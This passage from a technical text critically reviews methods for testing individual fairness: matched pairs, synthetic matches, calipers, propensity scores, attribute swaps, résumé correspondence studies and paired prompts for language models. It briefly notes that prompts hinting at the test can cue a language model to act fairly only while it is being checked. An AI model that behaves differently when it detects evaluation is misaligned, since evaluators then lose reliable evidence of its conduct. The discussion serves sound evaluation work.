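Increasing the German set from 200 to 1,000 records also added the 800 records that the network was trained on. Networks often fit their training data more closely than new data, so the attributions may have followed a different pattern for those people. Some of the rise from 0.525 to 0.708 could come from this rather than from closer matches. The Dutch experiment is stronger evidence that match distance affects the score, because distance and score changed together over a range of sizes.

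A p-value also doesn't measure how large a difference is. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs on networks they had deliberately made unfair, and the test detected the unfairness more reliably as the number of pairs grew. An unfair network can get a better score simply because the evaluator used fewer pairs, and with enough pairs, a trivial difference can produce a score below 0.05.

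High scores are also hard to interpret. If an evaluator drew two unmatched samples from the same population, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would average about 0.5. Scores near 1 occur because matching makes the two samples more alike than random shuffling does. A fair model's score therefore largely reflects how close the matches are. The German score of 0.525 is about what a fair network would get without any matching, if the two groups had similar features. Poor matches made this score less reassuring, but it is still well above 0.05, so the network passed the test on average with either set of records.

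German credit is a poor dataset for testing sex discrimination. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, explains that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex, because single men share a code with women who were not single. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) still derives a separate column for sex from that code, and Wang and colleagues also label the German groups female and male. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls experiments that extract sex from the data "noisy at best". Mixing women and men in both groups should make the groups more alike, so the coding error probably does not explain the low score, but it means that many of the 100 pairs may not have consisted of a woman and a man.

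An evaluator could learn more by repeating the Dutch experiment on the data at hand than by following a fixed rule. If the result is still changing when the last records are added, the matches are not yet close enough. The evaluator should also report the match distances and a measure of the difference that does not depend on the number of pairs, such as the MMD.

### Synthetic matches

When there are too few real matches, Wang and colleagues suggest generating artificial ones. To find a match for a woman, they fit a kernel density estimate to the men's records, which is higher where more men have similar features. Drawing an artificial man from this estimate amounts to picking a real man at random and adding random noise to his features. They draw between 100 and 2,000 candidates and keep the one closest to the woman.

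They tested artificial matches on the German credit dataset with logistic regression, a simpler model in which they could set the influence of sex by hand. With real matches, a model that gave sex no weight scored below 0.60 on average, and the score varied widely between runs. With artificial matches, the scores came closer to what they expected from models known to be fair or unfair. Drawing 2,000 candidates instead of 100 made only a modest difference. They recommend artificial matches as a supplement and prefer real matches when the dataset is large enough.

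The noise determines where artificial men can appear. Suppose an evaluator wants a match for C and adds noise with a standard deviation of 6,000 to income and 2.5 years to credit history. D is the closest man to C, but he is two of these standard deviations above her in both features. Only about one artificial man in 5,800 would have both an income and a credit history as low as C's, so a set of 2,000 would usually include none. More noise would solve this, but it would also create men for whom the data provide no evidence.

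Noise can also produce unrealistic people. If it changes each feature separately, it may give a 22-year-old 20 years of employment. Wang and colleagues also convert categories into numbers, such as 1 for renting and 2 for owning a home, so a candidate could get a value of 1.4. The estimate becomes less reliable as the number of features grows, for the same reason that real matches become scarce.

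The evaluator can run the lender's model on an artificial man's features, but because he has no history, the evaluator cannot know whether a loan officer would have approved him or whether he would have repaid. Synthetic matches are therefore suited to testing a model that the evaluator can run, but not to testing past decisions.

Even then, a very close match can make the test too easy. A model that does not use sex gives C and an artificial man with exactly the same features the same score and the same attributions. As with the twin test, the model would pass even if it relied heavily on a proxy such as postcode. The improved scores for German credit therefore show that the artificial matches were closer, but not that they resembled men who might really apply.

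Other ways of generating data depend on similar assumptions. Lazri and colleagues divide the feature space into cells and use a trained generator to add records to cells that contain few real ones. This works only if the generator has learned the right pattern where data were sparse. Ramineni and colleagues consider a bank that has its customers' savings and occupations but not their race, and link the bank's data to a second dataset that contains occupation and race. One of their methods assumes that race is unrelated to savings or loan outcomes among people with the same occupation. If that is false, the artificial records will understate the differences between racial groups.

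In their experiments, the artificial data gave fairness measures close to those from real data. But these were group measures, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates among people who would repay. Errors in individual records can cancel out in a group average, whereas a comparison between C and one artificial man depends entirely on that man's record. An evaluator could check the records more directly by hiding some real men who closely match women in the data, generating artificial matches for the same women, and comparing the two sets. This would test the method only for women who have real matches, so it could not show whether the artificial match for someone like C is realistic.

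## How unrepresentative data change who is compared

More records bring closer matches only if both groups have members in the same parts of the feature space. In the loan example, C earns 30,000 and no man in the data earns less than 42,000. An evaluator needs to know why poorer men are missing before looking for a better match for C, because the reason determines whether collecting more data would help.

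### Three explanations for the same data

*Counterpart Fairness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes three situations that can produce a gap between two groups in a dataset. The examples below apply them to the lender.

- The groups really differ. The men who apply for these loans earn more than the women, and any large, careful sample would show it.
- The lender sampled one group unevenly. It kept men's records only from a branch in a wealthy district, and the poorer men applied elsewhere.
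- One group is too small. The applicants include plenty of poorer men, but the three in the data happen to be well paid.

The six rows of data would be identical in all three cases. The effect of small samples is the easiest to calculate. If two groups have the same distribution of scores, with standard deviation σ, the gap between their sample averages will still be about

√(2/π) × σ × √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

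on average, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in each sample. Within each sex, the loan scores have a standard deviation of about 0.20, so two samples of three would typically differ by 0.13 through chance alone. With 30 women and 970 men, the figure falls to 0.030. Ten times as many men would hardly change it, while ten times as many women would reduce it to 0.011.

The error from biased sampling doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A million records from the wealthy district would describe that district precisely, but not the whole population. An uneven sample may also hide a real gap between the groups as easily as it creates a false one.

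Wang, Zhou and colleagues do not try to separate biased sampling from real differences, because the two can look the same in the data. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need outside information, such as local income statistics or an account of how the lender collected its records.

The right response to a difference in performance between groups depends on its cause. Participants in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) tended to favour options that preserved such differences when they knew about them. The paper argues that this may be justified when one group's cases are harder to predict, but that equalising performance may be justified when the differences are due to biased sampling.

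Biased sampling can mislead an evaluator even when the matches are exact. Suppose loan officers recorded a woman's application only if she had a guarantor but recorded every man's, and the data omit guarantors. A woman and a man with the same income and credit history would look alike, but her guarantor would make her the safer borrower, so equal scores would seem fair while undervaluing her. *Understanding Challenges to the Interpretation of Disaggregated Evaluations of Algorithmic Fairness* warns more generally that when selection bias has shaped the data, neither comparing groups nor testing for conditional independence is reliable without explicit assumptions about how the selection happened. Matching is one way to test for conditional independence, which means that group membership makes no further difference once certain features are held fixed.

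### Overlap

Overlap is the extent to which both groups have members in the same region of the feature space. If e(x) is the probability that an applicant with features x is a woman, the groups overlap at x when

0 < e(x) < 1.

Groups with very different averages can still overlap, like the minority and majority in the two-cluster example.

The expected number of men close enough to match C is n × q, where n is the number of men in the data and q is the share of men who resemble her. If q is 1 in 10,000, a dataset of 100,000 men will contain about ten possible matches. But if C's record reflects a starter loan that only women could get, q is 0, and adding more men to the data will not produce a match.

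Overlap also tends to shrink as the number of features grows. Suppose two equally large groups differ by only 0.3 standard deviations on each feature, and the features are unrelated and normally distributed. A person's group is then hard to predict from a single feature but becomes easy to predict when many are combined.

| Features | Best possible accuracy in guessing the group | People whose group is less than 90% certain |
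|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 100% |
| 10 | 68% | 96% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% |
| 100 | 93% | 21% |
| 400 | 99.9% | 0.4% |

These figures describe the whole population, so a bigger sample would not improve them. Correlated features usually separate the groups more slowly, but an evaluator who adds features to make the comparison more thorough may still have hardly anyone left to compare. Features irrelevant to the task have the same effect if they reveal the group.

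### The caliper and its price

The price of a caliper is lower coverage, the share of a group for whom an acceptable match exists.

| Caliper | Women with a match | Coverage | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 33% | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | A and B | 67% | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | A, B and C | 100% | 0.16 |

A caliper of 0.10 excludes C, the poorest applicant. If the evaluator started from the men, it would also exclude F, so the comparison would cover only the middle of the income range.

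The figure of 0.065 therefore describes only women who resemble men in the data. C's score is 0.20, and a man exactly like her could have received anything from 0 to 1. Her gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.80, which puts the average gap for all three women between −0.02 and 0.31. Only further assumptions, such as a model that predicts scores for poorer men, can narrow that range.

A comparison of matched pairs can miss serious unfairness toward people who have no match. Suppose 700 of 1,000 women have close male matches, and the lender treats them exactly like those men. The other 300 have no close match because they earn less than any man in the data, and the lender scores each of them 0.30 lower than it would score a man in the same position. The average gap is 0 among the matched women but 0.09 across all 1,000.

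Wang, Zhou and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with artificial data. Their smaller group had 150 people, including 50 with counterparts in the larger group and 100 in a separate region of the data. The larger group had 1,050 members, so it dominated the training of a simple classifier, which then misclassified many of the 100 isolated people. The gap in favourable outcomes was 0.445 between the whole groups but only 0.038 when only counterparts were compared.

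They then raised the smaller group's decision threshold from 0.50 to 0.85. This made the classifier more accurate for that group and reduced the overall gap to 0.065, but the gap between counterparts rose to 0.708. Wang, Zhou and colleagues emphasise this second result, in which matching reveals unfairness that is not visible in group averages. The first result shows the opposite danger, since an evaluator who looked only at the counterparts would have approved a classifier that served the isolated people badly.

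Evaluators should therefore report coverage next to every matched gap and describe the people they left out. In the loan example, reporting that A and B earn 46,000 on average and C earns 30,000 is enough to show readers that the result may not apply to poorer women.

### Matching on propensity scores

Qureshi and colleagues adjusted for differences between groups using propensity scores. A propensity score reduces a long list of features to one number, the estimated probability that a person belongs to a group, so an evaluator can easily find a woman and a man with nearly equal scores.

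But people with equal propensity scores can be very different borrowers. Suppose an extra 10,000 of income makes an applicant less likely to be a woman by the same amount as two extra years of credit history. A, with 40,000 and six years, would then have the same propensity score as a man with 60,000 and two years. Under the loan formula, they are 0.40 apart, further than C is from D.

In a large sample, these differences tend to cancel out, so matching on a correct propensity score makes the groups alike on average. That may be enough to estimate the average effect of a medical treatment, but individual fairness requires the two people in each pair to be alike. A stricter caliper on the propensity score does not guarantee this. Once the scores within pairs are almost equal, narrowing the caliper further discards pairs more or less at random, and chance differences grow because fewer pairs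 remain.

### How Counterpart Fairness works

Counterpart Fairness adds a second matching step to deal with this problem.

1. **Compare propensity scores.** A model predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features. Two people from different groups can be a pair only if the log odds of their predictions, log(p/(1 − p)), are close enough.
2. **Compare the features themselves.** Among the remaining candidates, the method looks for the nearest person under a learned Mahalanobis distance and builds one-to-one pairs.
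3. **Compare the predictions.** The evaluator calculates the gap in average predictions, or another group measure, for the matched people only.

The second step chooses the weights in the distance to minimize the total distance between matched people. This aim is flawed because a metric that placed everyone at distance 0 would achieve it perfectly. The weights therefore depend on where the search starts and when it stops. Wang, Zhou and colleagues start from the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, which reflects how the features vary together, and allow at most 100 small adjustments. Nobody judges which features should matter for the task, so the distance is closer to a statistical default than to the public metric that Dwork and colleagues had in mind.

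The caliper for the first step is also puzzling. Wang, Zhou and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of the differences between all possible pairs, which, taken literally, would exclude only the 10% of pairs that differ most.

They also prove a link with the Lipschitz condition. Let L be the largest permitted ratio of outcome difference to distance, which is 1 in the loan example, and let δ be the caliper. If a system complies, then

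matched gap ≤ L × average match distance ≤ L × δ.

The first inequality follows from the same argument as the earthmover limit, and the second holds because no match distance exceeds the caliper. For the lender, the matched gap of 0.065 is below the caliper of 0.10, so the looser limit does not detect a violation. But the gap exceeds the two pairs' average distance of 0.05, so at least one pair must break the condition, as A and D do.

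A paired t-test checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance would explain. It divides the average difference by its standard error, so it can detect a small bias that recurs across many pairs. With only A and B, the p-value is about 0.31, which is no evidence of bias. But the test can't distinguish consistent bias from consistent mismatch, so a fair lender could fail it if every woman's match earned slightly more than she did.

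### Results on four datasets

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried the method on hospital, criminal justice, income and credit data. The hospital data, MIMIC, cover intensive care patients with sepsis, and the task was to predict whether each patient received no ventilation, supplemental oxygen or invasive ventilation. The task with the criminal justice data, COMPAS, was to predict rearrest. For both tasks, they compared Black and White people and used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

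| Measure | MIMIC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White people in the data | 990 and 9,254 | 5,153 and 3,579 |
| Gap in average predictions, everyone | 0.035 | 0.275 |
| Gap in average predictions, matched people | 0.058 | 0.442 |
| Gap in average predictions, unmatched people | 0.048 | 0.218 |

The gaps after matching were statistically significant (p < 0.001), and Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that comparing whole groups had weakened the evidence of bias.

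The results also allow a rough estimate of how many people had a match. The hospital model's accuracy for Black patients was 0.737 for those with a match, 0.685 for those without and 0.700 overall, so about 29% of them, or 290 people, had a match. The same calculation for White defendants in the COMPAS data gives about 500 pairs, which would cover only 10% of the Black defendants. Such low coverage suggests that the matching was much stricter than the 90th-percentile rule implies.

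Before matching patients in the hospital data, Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed anyone in the top or bottom 2.5% on any of ten measures, including heart rate and blood pressure. If the measures were unrelated, this would exclude about 40% of patients. In intensive care, patients with extreme readings are often the sickest.

They tested the two matching steps separately on the hospital data. Ten of the 16 features differed significantly between the original groups, five after propensity score matching alone, and none after both steps. Two of the five, temperature and a measure of consciousness, had not differed significantly before matching, so the propensity scores may have made those comparisons worse.

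The lack of significant differences in the final result doesn't establish that the groups are similar, because small samples make differences harder to detect. For blood glucose, the relative difference between the groups almost doubled after both steps, from 0.6% to 1.2%, yet the p-value barely changed. Similar group averages also don't guarantee that the people in each pair are similar.

The features listed for the hospital model do not include race, and a model without race gives the same prediction to patients with identical features. The matched gap of 0.058 must therefore come from differences that remained within the pairs. If those differences were tiny, the model was exaggerating them, which would be a real failure of individual fairness, but if they were large, the matches were poor. The distribution of match distances would help show which explanation is right.

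In the COMPAS data, matching reversed the racial gap in how often the model correctly identified defendants who were rearrested. Among all defendants, it identified 59% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and 45% of the White ones. Among matched defendants, the figures were 27% and 70%. An evaluator who reported only one of these comparisons would mislead readers about whose rearrests the model misses.

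Wang, Zhou and colleagues left Adult and German credit out of the fairness analysis because they found no overlap between the groups. In both datasets, a random forest predicted the sensitive attribute with an F1 score of 1.00, so it made no mistakes. This is weak evidence that the groups never overlap, because a random forest can memorise its training data and they do not describe a test on new people. On COMPAS, the forest scored 0.97, while logistic regression, which is much less able to memorise, scored 0.63.

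Both datasets add to the doubt. In Adult, one of the features that contributed most to predicting race was a survey weight. The weight indicates roughly how many people in the population a respondent represents, which is irrelevant to who deserves a similar prediction. In German credit, the original records don't reliably identify women and men. Before concluding that nobody is comparable, an evaluator should remove irrelevant features and test the propensity model on people who were not in its training data.

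### Using the larger group to assess the smaller one

In *Peer-induced Fairness*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024) address the problem of a group with too few records. They estimate how a lender's model would have treated a small firm's loan application if the firm had been larger, using the average predicted approval of its "peers" among the larger firms. This has a clear advantage when records of small firms are scarce, because the evaluator draws the comparisons from larger firms, which have plenty.

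The data come from a UK telephone survey of small and medium-sized businesses between late 2012 and mid-2020. The sensitive attribute is firm size. Of the 4,159 firms, 1,719 were micro-firms, with fewer than ten employees and a turnover below £2 million. Banks approved 3,391 applications and rejected 768.

Fang and colleagues look for peers with an identification coefficient. For a firm with features x, it is

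- Pr(micro | x) / Pr(micro) if the firm is a micro-firm, and
- Pr(larger | x) / Pr(larger) if it is a larger firm.

Two firms are peers if their coefficients differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.3 standard deviations of the micro-firms' coefficients. The test draws 30 of a micro-firm's peers at random, averages their predicted chances of approval and repeats this 100 times. A statistical test then compares these averages with the micro-firm's own predicted chance.

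In effect, the coefficient measures how typical a firm's features are of its own size group, so two firms with the same features can have very different coefficients. Micro-firms make up 41.3% of the data. Suppose a micro-firm's features give it a 60% chance of being a micro-firm. Its coefficient is 0.60/0.413, or 1.45. A larger firm with exactly the same features has a coefficient of 0.40/0.587, or 0.68. That difference exceeds every possible value of the threshold, so the method does not treat the two firms as peers. It would instead pair the micro-firm with larger firms whose features give them only about a 15% chance of being micro-firms.

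Identical firms have equal coefficients only when their propensity score equals the share of micro-firms in the data. The proof behind the method omits this condition because it treats the probabilities of two firms' features as practically equal when there are many features, but equally rare records are not necessarily similar.

Only 2.48% of the micro-firms passed as fairly treated, while 41.51% had a significantly lower chance of approval than their peers and 56.40% had a significantly higher one. The percentages come from separate tests, so they do not add up to 100. These results may overstate unfairness, because a firm's score will nearly always differ from the average score of a varied set of firms, even under a fair system. Drawing 100 samples from the same peers also makes the average look more certain than it is if the test treats the samples as independent.

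Fang and colleagues also used a stricter standard, a difference of more than 10% of the firm's own predicted chance. Under it, 26.71% of the micro-firms were at a severe disadvantage. Banks had rejected 52.42% of these firms, compared with 9.97% of their peers. The researchers regard this as support for the method, but they trained the model on the banks' decisions, so firms with low predicted chances should have higher rejection rates whether or not the peers are comparable.

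All these percentages refer to 1,007 micro-firms. The other 712, or 41%, had 35 or fewer peers, and the researchers classed them as "Unknown". Many of these may be among the most distinctive micro-firms. A micro-firm's coefficient can reach 2.42, but a larger firm's can't exceed 1.70, so micro-firms with the highest coefficients can have no peers at all.

Fang and colleagues reduced the share of micro-firms in steps from 41.33% to 11.33% to check whether the method works with a very small group. About 95% of the firms tested in both versions kept the same result. This shows that the method is stable, but a method that compares firms with unsuitable peers could be just as stable. Fang and colleagues' method also needs enough micro-firms to estimate the propensity scores.

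Fang and colleagues explicitly assume that the two groups are comparable, and their argument depends mostly on this assumption. With data on thousands of larger firms, we can estimate precisely how a bank treats them on average, but the data show how it would treat a micro-firm only if some of those firms resemble the micro-firm in everything relevant to the loan.

### Features shaped by past discrimination

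Even a close match can hide discrimination if it depends on a feature that earlier discrimination has changed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the group differences in the Adult and German credit datasets largely to social history, yet their method matches individuals on such differences. Fang and colleagues include as a feature whether a bank had previously turned a firm down. If earlier lenders rejected micro-firms unfairly, using this feature makes those rejections seem like a legitimate reason for another.

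If employers pay the women in the loan example 15% less than men for the same work, then without that discrimination A would earn about 47,000, B about 61,000 and C about 35,000. A would earn 5,000 more than D while still scoring 0.10 lower, so the comparison would look worse for the lender. B would be 0.11 from E and would lose her match under a caliper of 0.10. C would be 0.32 from D instead of 0.37, still too far to count as a match.

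A lender could object that A has to repay the loan from her actual income, whoever is to blame for how low it is. This objection is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the lender itself treats women differently, but weaker if the question is whether lending passes on the effects of unequal pay. The evaluator can run the comparison with both actual and adjusted incomes to see how much the result depends on this choice.

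Past discrimination can also remove people from the comparison. If unequal pay has pushed some women's incomes below those of every man in the data, a caliper will exclude the women whom employers have treated worst.

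## Changing only the sensitive attribute

An evaluator who cannot find a man like C can copy C's own application and change "woman" to "man". This is an attribute swap, which changes the sensitive attribute in a record or text and leaves everything else as it was. The original and the copy form a counterfactual pair. The evaluator runs the lender's system on both versions and compares the scores:

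swap gap = s(man, x) − s(woman, x),

where x stands for all the other features.

The method needs no second person, so it seems to solve the shortage of close matches. Every woman has a match, so coverage is 100%. The match distance is 0 under any metric that ignores sex, so the Lipschitz condition requires equal scores, and nobody has to justify the weight given to income or credit history.

But the shortage of comparable men also limits this method. No man in the loan data earns less than 42,000, so a system trained on those data has no examples of men who earn 30,000. Its score for the male version of C is an extrapolation, and two equally accurate systems could give him very different scores. Like a synthetic match, the swapped record can test this system but not a loan officer's past decisions.

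### Systems that pass every swap

A swap gap above 0 is strong evidence that a system uses sex, but a gap of 0 is much weaker evidence that it is fair. If the lender deletes the column for sex, the swap changes none of the system's inputs, so both copies of every application get the same score. The system could still use proxies such as career breaks or postcodes, which are the same in both copies. A bank that practises redlining would therefore pass the swap test, as it passes the twin test.

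*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small hiring program that never reads ethnicity. It hires anyone whose college has a rank of 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group worsens a person's college rank by five places. Someone with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th gets 13 − 16 = −3 and is hired. With a college ranked 21st, the same person would get −8 and be rejected. Changing only ethnicity finds no unfair decisions. Changing college rank along with it requires a causal model, and doing so changed the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants.

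A swap test can also flag a system as unfair when it uses the attribute for a defensible reason. Under the fair affirmative action that Dwork and colleagues proposed, a lender deliberately treats some minority applicants differently from majority applicants with the same features. A swap would detect this difference but not the reason for it.

### Searching for discriminatory instances

Software testers call a record a discriminatory instance if changing only its sensitive attribute changes the system's decision. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. If it predicts "no" for a 23-year-old and "yes" for an otherwise identical 33-year-old, the first record is a discriminatory instance. Whether the difference is unfair depends on what the prediction is for, since earnings tend to rise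 with age.

The simplest way to find such records is to generate records at random and test them. A tool called Themis does this by swapping the attribute in each record and counting how often the decision changes. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (Nasiri, 2025) describes later tools that search more selectively. Aequitas first samples widely to find some discriminatory records, then looks for more near them. ADF moves towards the decision boundary, where swapping the attribute is most likely to change the decision. To do this, it uses the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each feature, so it needs access to the model's internals.

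Testers need a guided search because they usually cannot try every record. The datasets that Du and Chen used allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records. At a million records per second, a computer would finish the smallest set in about nine seconds and the largest in about 131 years.

Du and Chen's own method, CausalFT, can guide existing search tools. It first estimates which other feature the sensitive attribute affects most, such as marital status for age. The two members of a pair may then differ in both features, while the search varies the rest. Du and Chen tested CausalFT with six search tools, eight datasets and four types of model. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%) and found up to 420 more discriminatory instances, while adding at most about 270 seconds to the running time. Some of this gain may come from the broader definition of a pair.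 If a model treats an unmarried 23-year-old and a married 33-year-old differently, marital status alone may be the reason.

The number of instances that a search finds doesn't show how common discrimination is, because the search looks where decisions are easiest to change and finds more the longer it runs. Random sampling does give a rate, but only among possible records, many of which describe no real applicant. If neither method finds anything, the system may still discriminate somewhere, and ruling that out requires formal verification.

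Discriminatory instances are more useful for locating a fault. Akash and colleagues train a decision tree to describe where paired decisions disagree. For the hiring program, the tree produced 97 rules that covered 98% of the discriminatory instances. One rule covered applicants with 12 to 15 years of experience and a college ranked between about 15th and 17th, for whom five places make the difference between being hired and rejected. The researchers then used the rules as guardrails, which block or change the program's decision when an applicant matches one. This reduced discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2. On neural networks, guardrails removed between 40% and 70% of discriminatory instances. When a guardrail passes a blocked decision to a person, though, the result depends on whether that person decides fairly.

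### Records that describe nobody

Changing one column can produce a contradictory record. The Adult census data have columns for sex and family relationship, the latter with values such as "husband" and "wife". If an evaluator changes only a married man's sex, the new record describes a female husband, and the real data contain almost none.

Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, measured how often changing only the sensitive attribute misleads a test. They took 100 random test cases for a model that predicts income from the Adult data, and checked by hand whether each result still held after adjusting any related features. They reported a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%.

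| | Bare swap changed the prediction | Bare swap did not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed after adjustment | 37 | 14 |
| Prediction did not change after adjustment | 10 | 39 |

Changing only the sensitive attribute flagged 47 cases, 10 of them false alarms, and missed 14 of the 51 cases that the researchers considered discriminatory. In one false alarm, a Black cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and was listed as a husband lost a favourable prediction when his sex was changed to female. The favourable prediction returned when the researchers also changed "husband" to "wife". The false alarm showed that the model uses the sex column, but it was not evidence that the model would give a real woman a worse prediction.

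These error rates depend on the researchers' view of which features should change. In a class survey, Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to edit a man's record into that of a comparable woman who would receive a worse prediction, and nine succeeded. In all 12 reviews of the results, other students accepted the new records as realistic, but in six they said the records differed too much from the original, for example in the person's education. Some participants thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife, which other people might call a contradiction.

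Newer search tools are designed to avoid unnatural records. Nasiri mentions LIMI, which uses a generative adversarial network, where one model produces artificial records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the first learns to make them realistic. But swapping the sensitive attribute can still make a realistic record unrealistic, for example by changing a husband's sex to female. An evaluator could keep only those swapped records that have a real neighbour in the other group within a caliper. That would remove most of the female husbands, but also the male version of C, and coverage would again fall below 100%.

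### Correspondence experiments

Researchers swapped attributes in job applications long before they tested software this way. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of the sensitive attribute, usually the name, and count the replies. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, trace the method to an experiment published by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004. Employers called back applicants with distinctively White-sounding names substantially more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. Kline and colleagues later used the approach on a much larger scale in the US and found similar patterns.

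Unlike situation testing with live testers, a résumé study does not depend on how two people behave at an interview. Because an employer would be suspicious of two identical résumés, researchers often send similar ones and assign the names at random. This makes the two groups of applications equivalent on average, although the two résumés in a pair may not be. A difference in replies across thousands of applications is therefore strong evidence of discrimination, while one employer's choice between two applicants is only weak evidence.

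A first name may also suggest an applicant's age or their parents' social class as well as their race, and a surname may suggest religion or recent immigration. If employers avoid a name that they associate with poverty, researchers may mistake this for racial discrimination. The rejected applicant still has a complaint, since a name has no bearing on ability. Researchers can reduce the problem by using many names from each group and varying the social class that they suggest. Stating race directly on the résumé would avoid the problem, but few real applicants do this.

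Some attributes, such as age, cannot be changed alone even on a résumé. A 65-year-old applicant with a 30-year-old's work history would have decades of unexplained absence from work. Researchers who study age discrimination therefore have to decide how much additional experience makes an older applicant comparable to a younger one.

### Using experimental pairs to test hiring software

Researchers can also use the replies to correspondence experiments to find errors in the usual fairness measures. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used data from an age discrimination experiment that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The openings were for retail sales staff, administrative assistants, janitors and security guards. Employers called back about 19% of the applicants aged around 30 and 14% of those aged around 50 or 65. The researchers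 trained models to predict these callbacks, as a company might to automate its hiring.

They measured fairness by comparing false positive rates. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model selects but who should not have received a callback according to the data. But the data record what employers did. If an employer called back a weak applicant because she was young, she counts as a good choice in the data, and a model that copies the mistake is scored as correct. This error in the recorded outcomes is called label bias.

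The paper uses a hypothetical example to show how much label bias can matter. In the original data, 100 younger and 100 older applicants are labeled as not deserving a callback. Correcting the labels changes 20 younger applicants from callback to rejection and 20 older applicants from rejection to callback.

| Applicants | Should not get a callback | Selected by the model anyway | False positive rate |
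|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, original labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, original labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The model's selections don't change, but 15 younger applicants who had counted as correct choices now count as mistakes, and 15 older applicants change from mistakes to correct choices. The gap between the groups rises from 10 to about 31 percentage points.

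With ordinary hiring records, nobody knows how many labels to correct, because the younger applicants might have been better qualified. In the experiment, the researchers had made the qualifications comparable, so without discrimination younger and older applicants should have had about equal callback rates. Sariola and colleagues corrected labels until the two rates matched. They chose which labels to correct by estimating how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback.

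They then tested a common remedy, resampling the training data so that both groups have the same callback rate. In some cases, models trained this way appeared fair under the original labels but had a disparity of about 10 percentage points under the corrected ones. Training on corrected labels reduced disparities by up to 60% compared with this remedy. When the researchers deliberately made the sample unrepresentative, the usual measure could misidentify the disadvantaged group, so that a model that seemed to discriminate against younger applicants actually discriminated against older ones.

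The experiment gives stronger evidence of how many labels need correcting than of which ones. A different way of estimating the effect of age would change different labels and could produce a different disparity. Even so, a company that relies on its own past decisions has no comparable way to find out how many of them were wrong.

### Paired résumés

A company can test its hiring software by running the résumés through it, without sending them to employers. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write the résumés. One step writes a résumé with no signs of identity, and a separate step adds a signal of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Separating the steps is meant to keep the second from changing the applicant's qualifications. They also recommend scoring the résumés with a different family of models from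 the one that wrote them, in case a model gives higher scores to text in its own style.

Their demonstration used five job openings, 100 basic candidates and ten versions of each candidate, one neutral and nine with an added signal. The ranking software turned each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranked candidates by how similar their résumé's list was to the job description's. The researchers applied nine measures to each of the ten versions. Changes in score, in who made the shortlist and in error rates were within the chosen limits for every version. The average change in rank and the overall quality of the ranking were borderline.

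One of the borderline results came from the neutral version, which contains no demographic signal. Something other than bias must have caused that result, such as a mediocre ranking or a badly chosen limit. Without the neutral version, an evaluator could easily have blamed a similar result on the applicants' sex or age.

Some of the candidates were deliberately unsuitable for the job, which matters because software can pass a swap test while ignoring qualifications. For example, a tool that ranked applicants by résumé length would treat both members of nearly every pair alike and still be useless for hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 study of résumé screening, notes that fairness evaluations often assume the tool is competent, but that a measurement is valid only if the underlying evaluation process is reliable.

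Other work uses swaps to choose which decisions a person should review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to identify the decisions that would change under a swap, and compares this with the simpler policy of reviewing everyone in the disadvantaged group. The swap-based approach could save reviewers from checking many decisions that group membership did not affect. But the two real datasets it was tested on, Adult and COMPAS, cover income and criminal justice, so the results may not carry over to job applications.

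### Writing pairs of prompts

Language models now give advice as well as scores, and evaluators test them with pairs of prompts that differ only in the person described. Such pairs are harder to write than they seem. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) present a protocol for testing how language models treat different communities in Iraq. They have not yet tested any models, but they checked their first set of prompts, 58 items in 25 groups. Alseelawi found that 24 of the 25 groups failed at least one check. Aljumaily, reviewing the same set independently, accepted only four.

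Several of the faults could occur in any language.

- **Bundled attributes.** Two pairs each compared people from an Arab province with people from a Kurdish one, so they changed ethnicity as well as region.
- **Hints about the test.** Three prompts asked the model to write "with the same depth and style" or gave similar instructions, which tells it to behave fairly while the evaluator is checking whether it does.
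- **Unequal questions.** One pair asked about the beliefs of two communities, although one publishes its beliefs and the other keeps some of them private. A shorter answer about the second would not be a sign of bias.
- **Broken grammar.** Arabic verbs and pronouns change with gender, so swapping a single word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the model may react to the error.

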